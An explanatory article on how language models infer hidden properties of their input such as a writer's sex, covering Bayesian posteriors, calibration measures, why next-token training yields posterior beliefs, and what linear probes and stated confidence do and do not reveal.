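# How language models represent uncertainty about their input, and how well calibrated those beliefs are

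## What it means for a language model to be uncertain about its input

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting its weights so that it gives more probability to the words that actually follow. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants start out this way, then learn to answer questions in a later stage called post-training.

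Much of what determines the next word is missing from the text. Suppose someone types, "I'm cooking for six on Saturday and two of them don't eat meat. Any ideas?" The message doesn't state the writer's age, sex or country, but each slightly affects how the writer would continue. For example, a British writer is more likely than an American to call a zucchini a courgette. A person guessing the rest would consider several possibilities and judge how likely each one is. Researchers want to know whether language models have an internal equivalent of this, and whether the probabilities they assign are well calibrated.

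One small experiment suggests that a language model can represent uncertainty about its input, though the probabilities can look odd. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a linear probe (a simple linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations) to estimate the user's sex from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta. On a neutral message, the probe gave "male" a probability of 0.94. The phrase "as a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Both changes were in the right direction, but 0.50 is too high for a user who has just called herself a mum, and 0.94 is strangely high for a message with almost no evidence of the user's sex. The probe may account for some of the 0.94, since a follow-up in the post's comments reported that the model itself answered "male"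 78% of the time when the question came directly after one neutral message.

Saying exactly what is wrong with such numbers takes a little probability theory.

### Inferring a hidden source

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position it holds a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Any information about the writer that affects the next token must be in that final vector.

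A latent variable is a property of the text or its source that the text does not state and a reader has to infer, such as the writer's age. It can also be as small as the function of a word ending. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the English ending "-s", which can mark a plural ("trees"), a possessive ("Dylan's") or a verb ("runs"), so a reader has to infer which from the context.

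The simplest useful case has two possible sources and two possible words. Source A writes the word H with probability 0.8 and otherwise T. Source B writes H with probability 0.4 and otherwise T. A document comes from one of them, and before reading it each is equally likely. These starting probabilities are the prior. The document begins H, H, T. The likelihood of a source is the probability that it would write just this text: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for A, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for B. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each source once the text is known:

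p(A | text) = p(A) × p(text | A) / p(text)

The equal priors cancel, which leaves 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.096) = 0.128 / 0.224 = 0.571 for A and 0.429 for B.

The probability that the next word is H is the average of the two sources' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, which is 0.571 × 0.8 + 0.429 × 0.4 = 0.629. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) write the general form of this average as an integral over latent concepts, and they define a belief state as a probability distribution over such concepts given the text so far. "Belief" here means only this distribution and does not imply that a model is conscious.

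The arithmetic is easier with odds. The posterior odds of A against B equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)), each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount regardless of what came before it. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An H is twice as probable under A as under B, so it adds 1 bit to the log-odds of A, while a T is a third as probable and subtracts 1.585 bits.

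| Text so far | Odds A : B | Log-odds (bits) | Posterior for A | Probability that the next word is H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| H | 2 : 1 | +1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| H H | 4 : 1 | +2 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| H H T | 4 : 3 | +0.415 | 0.571 | 0.629 |

The prior can outweigh strong evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, gives the example of an HIV screening test in a population where about one person in 100,000 carries the virus. A positive result favours infection by 500 to 1, but the odds of infection are then still only about 1 to 200.

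The sex probe's odd readings are easier to diagnose in log odds. Using natural logarithms, the starting reading of 0.94 is +2.75, 0.996 is about +5.5 and 0.50 is 0, so "dad of three" and "mum of three" shifted the reading by the same amount in opposite directions. A shift of 2.75 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 16, as if women wrote "as a mum of three" only sixteen times as often as men. The true ratio must be far larger. If the reading is treated as a posterior, it starts from a doubtful prior and gives a decisive phrase far too little weight.

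An ideal observer is a calculation that applies Bayes' rule exactly, using the true process behind the data (here, the two sources and the even prior). For H, H, T it gives a posterior of 0.571, and no reader could improve on that from those three words. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that an agent who wants the best average outcome, and who knows how observations arise, can choose optimally from the posterior alone.

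### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Nobody knows the true process behind ordinary text, so nobody can compute the ideal observer's answer for the cooking message. But if researchers have many messages by writers whose sex they know, they can test calibration by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 60 of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of 100 with a forecast of 0.9, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) illustrates.

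Take 1,000 three-word documents, half from each source. The ideal observer's forecasts depend only on how many H's a document contains, and the expected counts are these:

| H's in the document | Forecast for A | Documents | Of which from A | Frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 112 | 4 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 264 | 48 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 336 | 192 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 288 | 256 | 0.889 |

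The forecasts match the frequencies in every row. A forecaster who never opens the documents and always gives A a probability of 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated, because 500 of the 1,000 documents come from A, but this forecaster has learned nothing from them. Simeone shows that, in general, the exact posterior and the base rate are both perfectly calibrated.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives another version of this example, with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks worse calibrated because 20% of the 10% forecasts came true. Unlike the two-source table, this result depends partly on the luck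 of a single conclave, and over many conclaves the informed forecaster might be calibrated too.

A forecaster can also read carefully and still go wrong. For example, one that counts every word twice doubles the log-odds. Its forecasts for documents with zero, one, two and three H's become 0.001, 0.047, 0.640 and 0.985. These rank the documents correctly but are all too extreme. Comparing the three forecasters makes it easier to see how the standard measures differ.

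*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin (*V-ECE*, 2026). It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

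AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen document from A gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one from B, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so it doesn't measure calibration.

Two further measures require the exact posterior. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of exact to stated probabilities, weighted by the exact probabilities. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses it to train probes and to report how far the decoded beliefs are from the Bayesian ones. R-squared is the share of the variation in the exact posteriors that the forecasts account for. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained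 LLMs* (2026) uses it to score its probes.

For the three-word documents, with one ECE bin for each distinct forecast, the results are:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | KL divergence (bits) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0 | 0.154 | 0.842 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.319 | 0 |
| Counts each word twice | 0.090 | 0.163 | 0.842 | 0.118 | 0.905 |

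The forecaster who ignores the documents has a better ECE than the one who overreacts to them, and the overreacting forecaster has the same AUROC as the ideal observer. An R-squared of 0.905, which would look like a success in most papers, is compatible with using every piece of evidence twice. Höltgen prefers a broader definition of calibration, on which the forecasts over some chosen set of cases need only add up to the number of events that occur. Over the full thousand documents, the double-counting forecaster nearly passes this test too. Its forecasts add up to 511, against 500 documents from A, because its errors at the high and low ends almost cancel. The result of this test therefore depends heavily on which sets one checks.

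The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) decomposes it into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, and discrimination is how much the forecasts improve on that score by separating the cases. The ideal observer scores 0 − 0.096 + 0.250 = 0.154, while the forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0 − 0 + 0.250 = 0.250.

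The trade-off occurs in practice. Resin re-evaluated a published method for recalibrating image classifiers, which its inventors had judged mainly by a calibration error of their own design. On one standard image set, averaged over seven classifiers, the method cut miscalibration to a seventh, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0% and the Brier score more than doubled. On a harder set, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. So a calibrated belief about the writer of a message is a good posterior only if it also uses all the information the message gives about the writer.

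### Uncertainty about the input, the next word and the answer

In the literature on language models, "uncertainty" has several meanings, and a finding about one can easily be mistaken for a finding about another. Here, uncertainty about the input refers to the posterior over latent variables, such as the 0.571 for source A. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "input uncertainty" in a related sense, for ambiguous or incomplete prompts such as "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not resolve. Likewise, better training cannot raise the posterior for source A above 0.571 without making it wrong, but a longer document can provide evidence that justifies a higher value.

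Uncertainty about the source of a text is different from uncertainty about the next word. After a thousand words from source A, the posterior for A is practically 1, but the probability that the next word is H is still only 0.8. Conversely, after "To whom it may", the next word is almost surely "concern", but we still know very little about who wrote the letter.

Two forecasters can give the next word the same probability but hold different beliefs about its source. After H, H, T, the ideal observer gives H a probability of 0.629, and so would a forecaster convinced that the document came from a single source C that always writes H with probability 0.629. Their predictions differ only for longer sequences. The ideal observer gives two H's in a row a probability of 0.434, compared with the other forecaster's 0.395, because the first H would make the ideal observer think A more probable, and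 therefore another H more probable.

Uncertainty is harder to measure in real language because many phrases share a meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that must assess a patient. Under one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under a reworded prompt with the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case stays at 0.60. That total isn't necessarily the probability that the patient needs urgent care. A comparison with cases whose correct posterior is known might map it to 0.51. Dixon treats words as measurements of the hidden state, so their probabilities must be calibrated before they can be interpreted as a posterior.

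Most work on "confidence" in language models concerns whether the model's own answer is correct, which is different from uncertainty about the input. Someone who has seen H, H, T and is asked for the likelier source can be certain that "A" is the correct answer, even though the probability that the source is A is only 0.571. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) measures confidence in an answer by sampling many answers to one question, grouping those that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and taking the share of the largest group. By this measure, base models, which have had no post-training, are well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. The calibration breaks down after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, and also when the model reasons step by step before it answers. These results cover answers to trivia and mathematics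 questions, and don't show how well the same models infer who is asking.

Probes can also be trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does this for forecasts of real events, reaching an AUROC of about 0.76 from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning. Two probe designs, both using activations from the same model, separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was much better calibrated.

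## Why next-token training should produce posterior beliefs

A language model is pretrained only on tokens, with no labels for the author of a text, its topic or the process that produced it. Still, a short mathematical argument shows that a good enough predictor must behave as though it had inferred these things.

### From log loss to the posterior

Pretraining scores a model by its log loss, also called cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.125 loses 3 bits. If the next token really follows a distribution p and the model predicts q, then

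expected loss = entropy of p + KL divergence of q from p

The model cannot change the entropy, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the true conditional distribution gives the lowest loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes from the same equation that pretraining promotes calibration, as long as the training data represent the task.

The next step is to work out what the true conditional distribution looks like when text comes from several sources. Suppose that nature picks a source s with prior probability p(s), and the source then writes the text. By the definition of conditional probability,

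p(next | text) = Σ p(s) × p(text | s) × p(next | s, text) / p(text)

where the sum runs over the sources. By Bayes' rule, p(s) × p(text | s) / p(text) is the posterior p(s | text), which leaves

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | s, text) × p(s | text)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. A model that reaches the lowest possible loss must output exactly these probabilities, however it computes them internally.

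We can calculate how much training rewards accurate beliefs in the example with two sources, where A writes H with probability 0.8 and B writes it with probability 0.4. A model that ignores the first three words and always gives H a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.971 bits on the fourth word, compared with 0.924 for the ideal observer. Inferring the source therefore reduces the loss on that word by 0.047 bits. The benefit of refining a belief shrinks as the belief becomes more extreme. If the correct posterior for A is 0.999 and the model uses 0.970, it gives H a probability of 0.788 instead of 0.800, which raises the average loss by about 0.0006 bits. Training on such data puts very little pressure on a model to distinguish "probably A" from "almost certainly A".

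### Learning from examples as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this formula to explain in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's predictions but not its weights. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of the phenomenon. Their version replaces the sum with an integral over latent concepts:

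p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

One prompt from Xie and colleagues lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gives the highest probability to "Polish". The researchers argue that the model learned in pretraining to infer what kind of document a text comes from, because this helps it predict later sentences, and that it uses the same inference to identify the task the examples share.

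However, prompts don't look like the training documents. A biography usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, and hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such jump in a prompt is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, if each example gives more information about the concept than the mismatch can cancel. In the two-source example, if A is the true source, each word adds an average of 0.483 bits to the log-odds of A (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.585). Odd formatting that removed up to 0.3 bits per word would slow the inference without stopping it, but at 0.6 bits the guarantee would no longer hold.

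The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly and that the documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic data of this kind. The networks learned in context, and the latent concepts in the data were crucial for this. But larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which a theory about the pretraining distribution alone cannot explain.

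Good in-context learning is also weak evidence of calibration. A model that counted every example twice would settle on the same concept as the ideal observer, but its confidence in that concept would rise too quickly.

### What a good predictor has to keep

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, turned the argument into predictions about activations. An embedding here is the vector from which a network's last layers compute the next-token distribution. If the prediction is perfect, this vector must be a *predictive sufficient statistic*, meaning a summary of the text that predicts the next token as well as the full text does. They identified three kinds of data for which theory gives such a summary:

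| How the data arise | A sufficient summary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from a source with unknown parameters | The sufficient statistics of the draws | The numbers of H's and T's from a coin of unknown bias |
| A hidden state that changes from step to step | The posterior over the next state | A hidden Markov model |
| Independent draws from one of a list of candidate sources | The posterior over the candidates | Sources A and B |

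The first row shows that a network can predict perfectly without explicitly storing a posterior. The posterior for the coin's bias can be calculated from the prior and the counts of H's and T's, so the network could store just the counts. A probe that recovers them shows that the network stores the evidence for a belief, but not whether it also calculates the posterior.

The first row covers more cases than it seems to, because of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items, so that H, H, T is as probable as T, H, H. De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws. This means it has the same probabilities as if someone had picked a hidden source from a prior and then drawn every item independently from that source, even if the sequence wasn't produced that way. *Architectural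 and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sequence must be infinite. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws would rule out both two reds and two blacks.

The theorem also offers a way to infer a belief from behaviour. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) follows de Finetti in treating uncertainty about a latent variable as uncertainty about unseen data. If the ideal observer generates thousands of long continuations of H, H, T, about 57% of them will settle at 80% H's and the other 43% at 40% H's, and these shares are the posterior. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, since word order matters, and a trained model's predictions may depend on order even when the data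 are exchangeable.

Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions on three-layer transformers. For a hidden Markov model with four states, a linear probe recovered the posterior over the next state with about 91% accuracy. Probing the same vector for the state on the single most likely path, which isn't needed for prediction, gave only 60% accuracy. In another test, the data were points scattered in one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time. To check that the network wasn't simply memorising its input, they tried to recover the first ten numbers of a sequence from the vector at the tenth. The probe recovered the tenth number perfectly, but the other nine only roughly.

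These were early tests, and they were least successful when uncertainty was greatest. With 20 points instead of 50, more rectangles were plausible, and the squared error of the decoded posterior rose from 0.008 to 0.173.

### What one next-token distribution hides

After H, H, T, the ideal observer and the forecaster who believes in a single source C make the same prediction for the next word, but different predictions for the next two words together. Under the mixture of A and B, two more H's have a probability of 0.571 × 0.8² + 0.429 × 0.4² = 0.434. Under C, they have a probability of 0.629² = 0.395. The predictions differ because one more H would raise the ideal observer's posterior for A from 0.571 to 0.727, and its probability for another H from 0.629 to 0.691, while the forecaster's would stay at 0.629.

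The gap can be much larger. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents who both give a coin a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The first thinks the coin is biased and the tosses are independent. The second thinks the coin lands the same way every time, and is two-thirds sure it always lands heads. The first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

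Such differences matter for decisions. Another of their examples is a service that recommends two films to a user who could be either of two types. One film will almost certainly please the first type and not the second, and a second film does the reverse. Two bland films each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random user. A service that judges films one at a time will choose the bland pair, which leaves a 13.5% chance that the user likes neither. With the other pair, the user will almost certainly like one of the films.

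Next-token training does penalise a model for getting these longer predictions wrong, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Riechers, a physicist who studies the theory of prediction, said that the best possible next-token predictor must also predict the entire future as well as possible. He traced the result to a paper by Shalizi and Crutchfield from about 2001. A model that merged two beliefs because they agreed about the next token would make worse predictions later in the text.

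Where a network must keep the belief depends on its design. A recurrent network reads each token once and carries a fixed-size memory forward, so anything it discards is lost. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step, so it could ignore the difference between the mixture and source C at the third word and work it out from scratch at the fourth. Its final vector therefore need not hold the full belief. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found distinctions of this kind spread across the layers of one small transformer but not in the last layer.

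### How far the argument reaches

Everything so far concerns a model with the lowest possible loss, which no real model has. For imperfect models, suppose a tester reads a passage and k further tokens, and has to judge whether those tokens came from the training distribution or the model. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that once a slightly larger network no longer lowers the loss appreciably, no tester below a certain size can do much better than chance. This is because a successful tester could be used to improve the model, by making the continuations it flags less likely. For example, a tester that looked for two H's after H, H, T would detect a model that believed in source C, given enough samples. The theorem applies to recurrent networks, and its guarantee is an average over all positions in all documents, so a model could satisfy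 it and still be badly wrong about a latent variable that matters in one text in ten thousand.

Some posteriors are also too hard to compute. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The writer could have picked two primes and multiplied them, but the reader has to factor the product. If factoring has no fast algorithm, a model of fixed size will fail when the primes are large enough, and it will remain uncertain about the latent variable even though the text completely determines it.

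The optimum also depends on the training distribution. If men wrote most of the training messages that resemble a prompt, a high prior for "male" is correct for that corpus, even if most users of the finished product are women.

Training also rewards inference only about latent variables that change the predictions. If left-handed and right-handed people wrote identically, training could not teach a model to tell them apart. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models may fall short even when the hidden state does affect the predictions. The researchers trained models on sequences, including moves in the board game Othello, and then fine-tuned them on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the true state. The Othello models tended to generalise based on which moves were legal next rather than on the board itself. A transformer trained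 on planetary orbits predicted positions accurately, but when fine-tuned to predict forces, it produced a law of gravity unlike Newton's. These tests measure what a model relies on when it learns a new task, so the activations could still encode the board.

Low loss also doesn't require a form that a linear probe can read. A network could scramble its belief in early layers and unscramble it later without increasing its loss. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) proves that a model's final representation is approximately a linear function of the *logarithm* of the posterior over concepts. The proof assumes a sufficiently varied set of possible next tokens and text that almost settles which concept is present. It therefore offers the least support where the posterior is spread over several possibilities, which is where calibration matters most. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle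 et al., 2024) shows that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none, so a linear encoding found in one model would not be an accident of its training run.

### From calibrated tokens to calibrated concepts

A model could be calibrated about tokens but miscalibrated about what its sentences mean. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why base models are mostly calibrated about meaning too. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70% probability, spread over many phrasings, but is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its loss by making all of those phrasings a little less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over a set of meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume, plausibly but without proof, that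 pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to base models to predict the models' own answers to school mathematics problems. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. When base models reasoned step by step, they became underconfident on these problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it appeared in too small a share of the samples.

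The result extends to a latent variable only if the continuation reveals it. Training text sometimes goes on to mention the writer's sex, so pretraining can correct the probabilities a model assigns to such statements. If no text mentions a property, this mechanism gives no reason to expect the model to be calibrated about it.

Post-training can remove the incentive for calibrated predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version, which was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The example of the two sources shows how rewards can reduce calibration. Suppose a model earns one point for correctly guessing the word after H, H, T, which is H with probability 0.629. Guessing H with that probability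 earns 0.533 points on average, while always guessing H earns 0.629. Training for reward therefore pushes the output probability of H towards 1, even if the activations still encode a posterior of 0.571 for source A.

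## How an internal belief is measured and what a calibrated probe shows

Because a model's output probabilities and its activations can disagree, anyone who wants to know what the model believes has to choose where to look, and the choice affects the answer. Researchers mostly use five instruments:

| Instrument | Training target | Loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer tokens | None beyond the model's own training | None | How likely is the model to give this answer to this question? |
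| Probability stated in words | None beyond the model's own training | None | What number does the model write when asked for one? |
| Probe trained on true labels | The truth, coded as 1 or 0 | Log loss | How well can a simple reader of the activations predict the truth? |
| Probe regressed on an ideal observer's posterior | The exact posterior, such as 0.571 | KL divergence or squared error | Do the activations hold what one needs to compute the exact posterior? |
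| Probe trained on the model's own judgments | The model's answers, or their probabilities | Log loss or squared error | Do the activations already determine what the model will answer? |

### Beliefs read from the output

A researcher can measure a belief from answer tokens by following the cooking message with "Is the writer a woman? Answer Yes or No" and reading the probabilities of the two answers from the next-token distribution. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.55, "No" gets 0.15, and the remaining 0.30 goes to openings such as "I" and "It". Rescaling the two answers to add up to 1 gives a 0.79 probability that the writer is a woman, but this assumes that the remaining 0.30 would split the same way.

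*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) notes that output probabilities belong to tokens, while a credence, or degree of belief, belongs to a proposition. Inferring a credence from token probabilities therefore requires a principle for deciding which tokens count as evidence. For example, a model asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* gives some probability even to "triangle", which neither affirms nor denies that he did. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes defining a model's credence in a proposition as the total probability of all the answers that affirm it.

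Dixon tested whether answer probabilities can recover a posterior that is known exactly. Dixon gave two small OpenAI models evidence about three possible states in 520 scenarios, took the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, and fitted a linear correction to their log ratios on 240 scenarios. When tested on 100 others, the average error was about 0.04 by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero for a perfect match.

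Without the correction, the entropy of the answer probabilities had about zero correlation with the entropy of the exact posterior. The correction raised the correlation to 0.74. When the prompt was paraphrased, the estimate stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other, but moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states reduced these figures to 71% and 81%. Because the correction learned its scale from exact posteriors, the experiment shows only that answer probabilities carry enough information to reconstruct the posterior. Dixon makes no claim about an inner belief.

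Asking the model for a probability is simpler, but its reply is generated text, and it may write "90%" because people often do. On a set of market reports, Dixon found that classifications based on the model's answer probabilities were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those based on the probabilities the same model wrote out.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives a stronger example. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Each of 20 copies of a model had learned to hint at a secret word but never write it, and the oracle had to name the word. When asked for its confidence from 0 to 100, one oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Across four oracles, the written numbers had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53, which is about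 as good as guessing.

The researchers then asked the same question with five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", and read the probability of each label instead of having the oracle write an answer. "Very high" was the most likely label on almost every sample, but its probability tended to be higher when the oracle was right (AUROC between 0.64 and 0.81), a difference that was lost when the oracle wrote out a single number.

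### What a probe learns from its labels

A linear probe for the writer's sex takes the activation vector h and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe's log-odds for "woman" are w·h + b, where the weights w define a direction in activation space and b is the log-odds when w·h is zero. To train the probe on true labels, a researcher sets y to 1 for texts by women and 0 for texts by men, then adjusts w and b to minimise the average log loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. More complex probes may add little, since two-layer probes did no better than linear ones in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026).

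Log loss favors calibration in a probe, as it does in a language model. For texts whose h gives the probe the same information, the loss is lowest when p equals the share of women among those texts.

Suppose a model's activations encode only one cue to the writer's sex. In a collection of texts, 900 contain the cue, and women wrote 630 of them, or 70%. The probe can't distinguish these texts, so it gives each a 0.70 probability that the writer is a woman. An ideal reader can do better by using the other evidence in the text. That evidence also points to a woman in 600 of the texts, where the correct posterior is 0.95, and to a man in the other 300, where it is 0.20. When asked, the model answers "woman" with probability 0.99 every time.

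| Source of the number | 600 texts | 300 texts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Probe trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Model's answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.294 |

A text from the larger group therefore has three different numbers: 0.70, 0.95 and 0.99. The probe's 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but it comes from the labels. If the researcher had used a different collection, in which women wrote only 40% of the texts with the cue, the probe would give 0.40 for the same text and the same activations. The model's credence can't depend on which texts someone collects after its training, so the probe's output is no evidence that the model holds a credence of 0.70.

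*Beyond calibration* (2022) describes the same problem in ordinary classifiers, where calibrated scores are commonly mistaken for true posterior probabilities. It gives an example of a calibrated classifier whose yes-or-no decisions are as accurate as possible, even though every score differs from the true posterior. The added error from treating different cases alike is called the *grouping loss*. In the earlier example with the ideal reader, it is 0.210 − 0.085 = 0.125, which is also the average squared distance between 0.70 and the ideal reader's posteriors. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) warns that recalibrating scores doesn't control the grouping loss.

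A probe regressed on the ideal reader's posterior would also give 0.70 for all 900 texts, the average of 600 values of 0.95 and 300 of 0.20. However, its average KL divergence from the ideal posterior would be 0.45 bits and its R-squared would be zero, which would show that something was missing. The ability to detect this is the main advantage of regression on exact posteriors, but researchers can use the method only when they know the process that produced the data, as with small transformers trained on synthetic sequences.

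A probe trained on the model's own answers would give 0.99, predicting those answers well but the writer's sex badly. The two kinds of probe may also read different parts of the same activations. Torrielli and colleagues cite Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction for written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction for correctness.

### How far the calibration carries over

If a probe gets its scale from its labels, its calibration should get worse when the data change. Most of the evidence on this concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, but the same statistics apply to its beliefs about a writer.

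In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe on a small forecasting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Both methods ranked the forecasts about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76. The probe's advantage was therefore that its probabilities were closer to how often forecasts were right. It had learned this match from thousands of labelled forecasts, while the stated probabilities had no such correction. On questions from Al Jazeera news, which differed from the training questions, the probe's ECE rose to 0.140, still lower than the 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

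The researchers repeated the comparison on two general-purpose GLM models, training only the probes. The probes' ECEs were 0.054 and 0.102, against 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence. On competition mathematics, however, the stated confidence of a model trained to be calibrated had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143) after a correction fitted on labelled data. The probe still ranked answers better than any alternative. A probe may therefore have a lower ECE than uncorrected stated confidence because the activations hold more information, because its scale has been fitted to data, or both.

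Torrielli and colleagues show that a calibrated score can contain very little information. One oracle's written confidence had an ECE of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.52. They fitted a standard correction on a random half of the samples, and the ECE on the other half fell to about 0.01. The correction could not improve the ranking, so the new score still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It did little more than give every answer the oracle's overall success rate.

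When they instead fitted the correction on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE fell from 0.69 only to 0.22, because some words are much harder to recover than others. The same correction worsened calibration on new words for another measure, the share of 20 sampled answers that agree, raising the ECE from 0.061 to 0.094.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar difference between ranking and calibration. On four sets of factual questions, its probes were far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probes could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but their probabilities were no longer well calibrated. They also failed to detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently.

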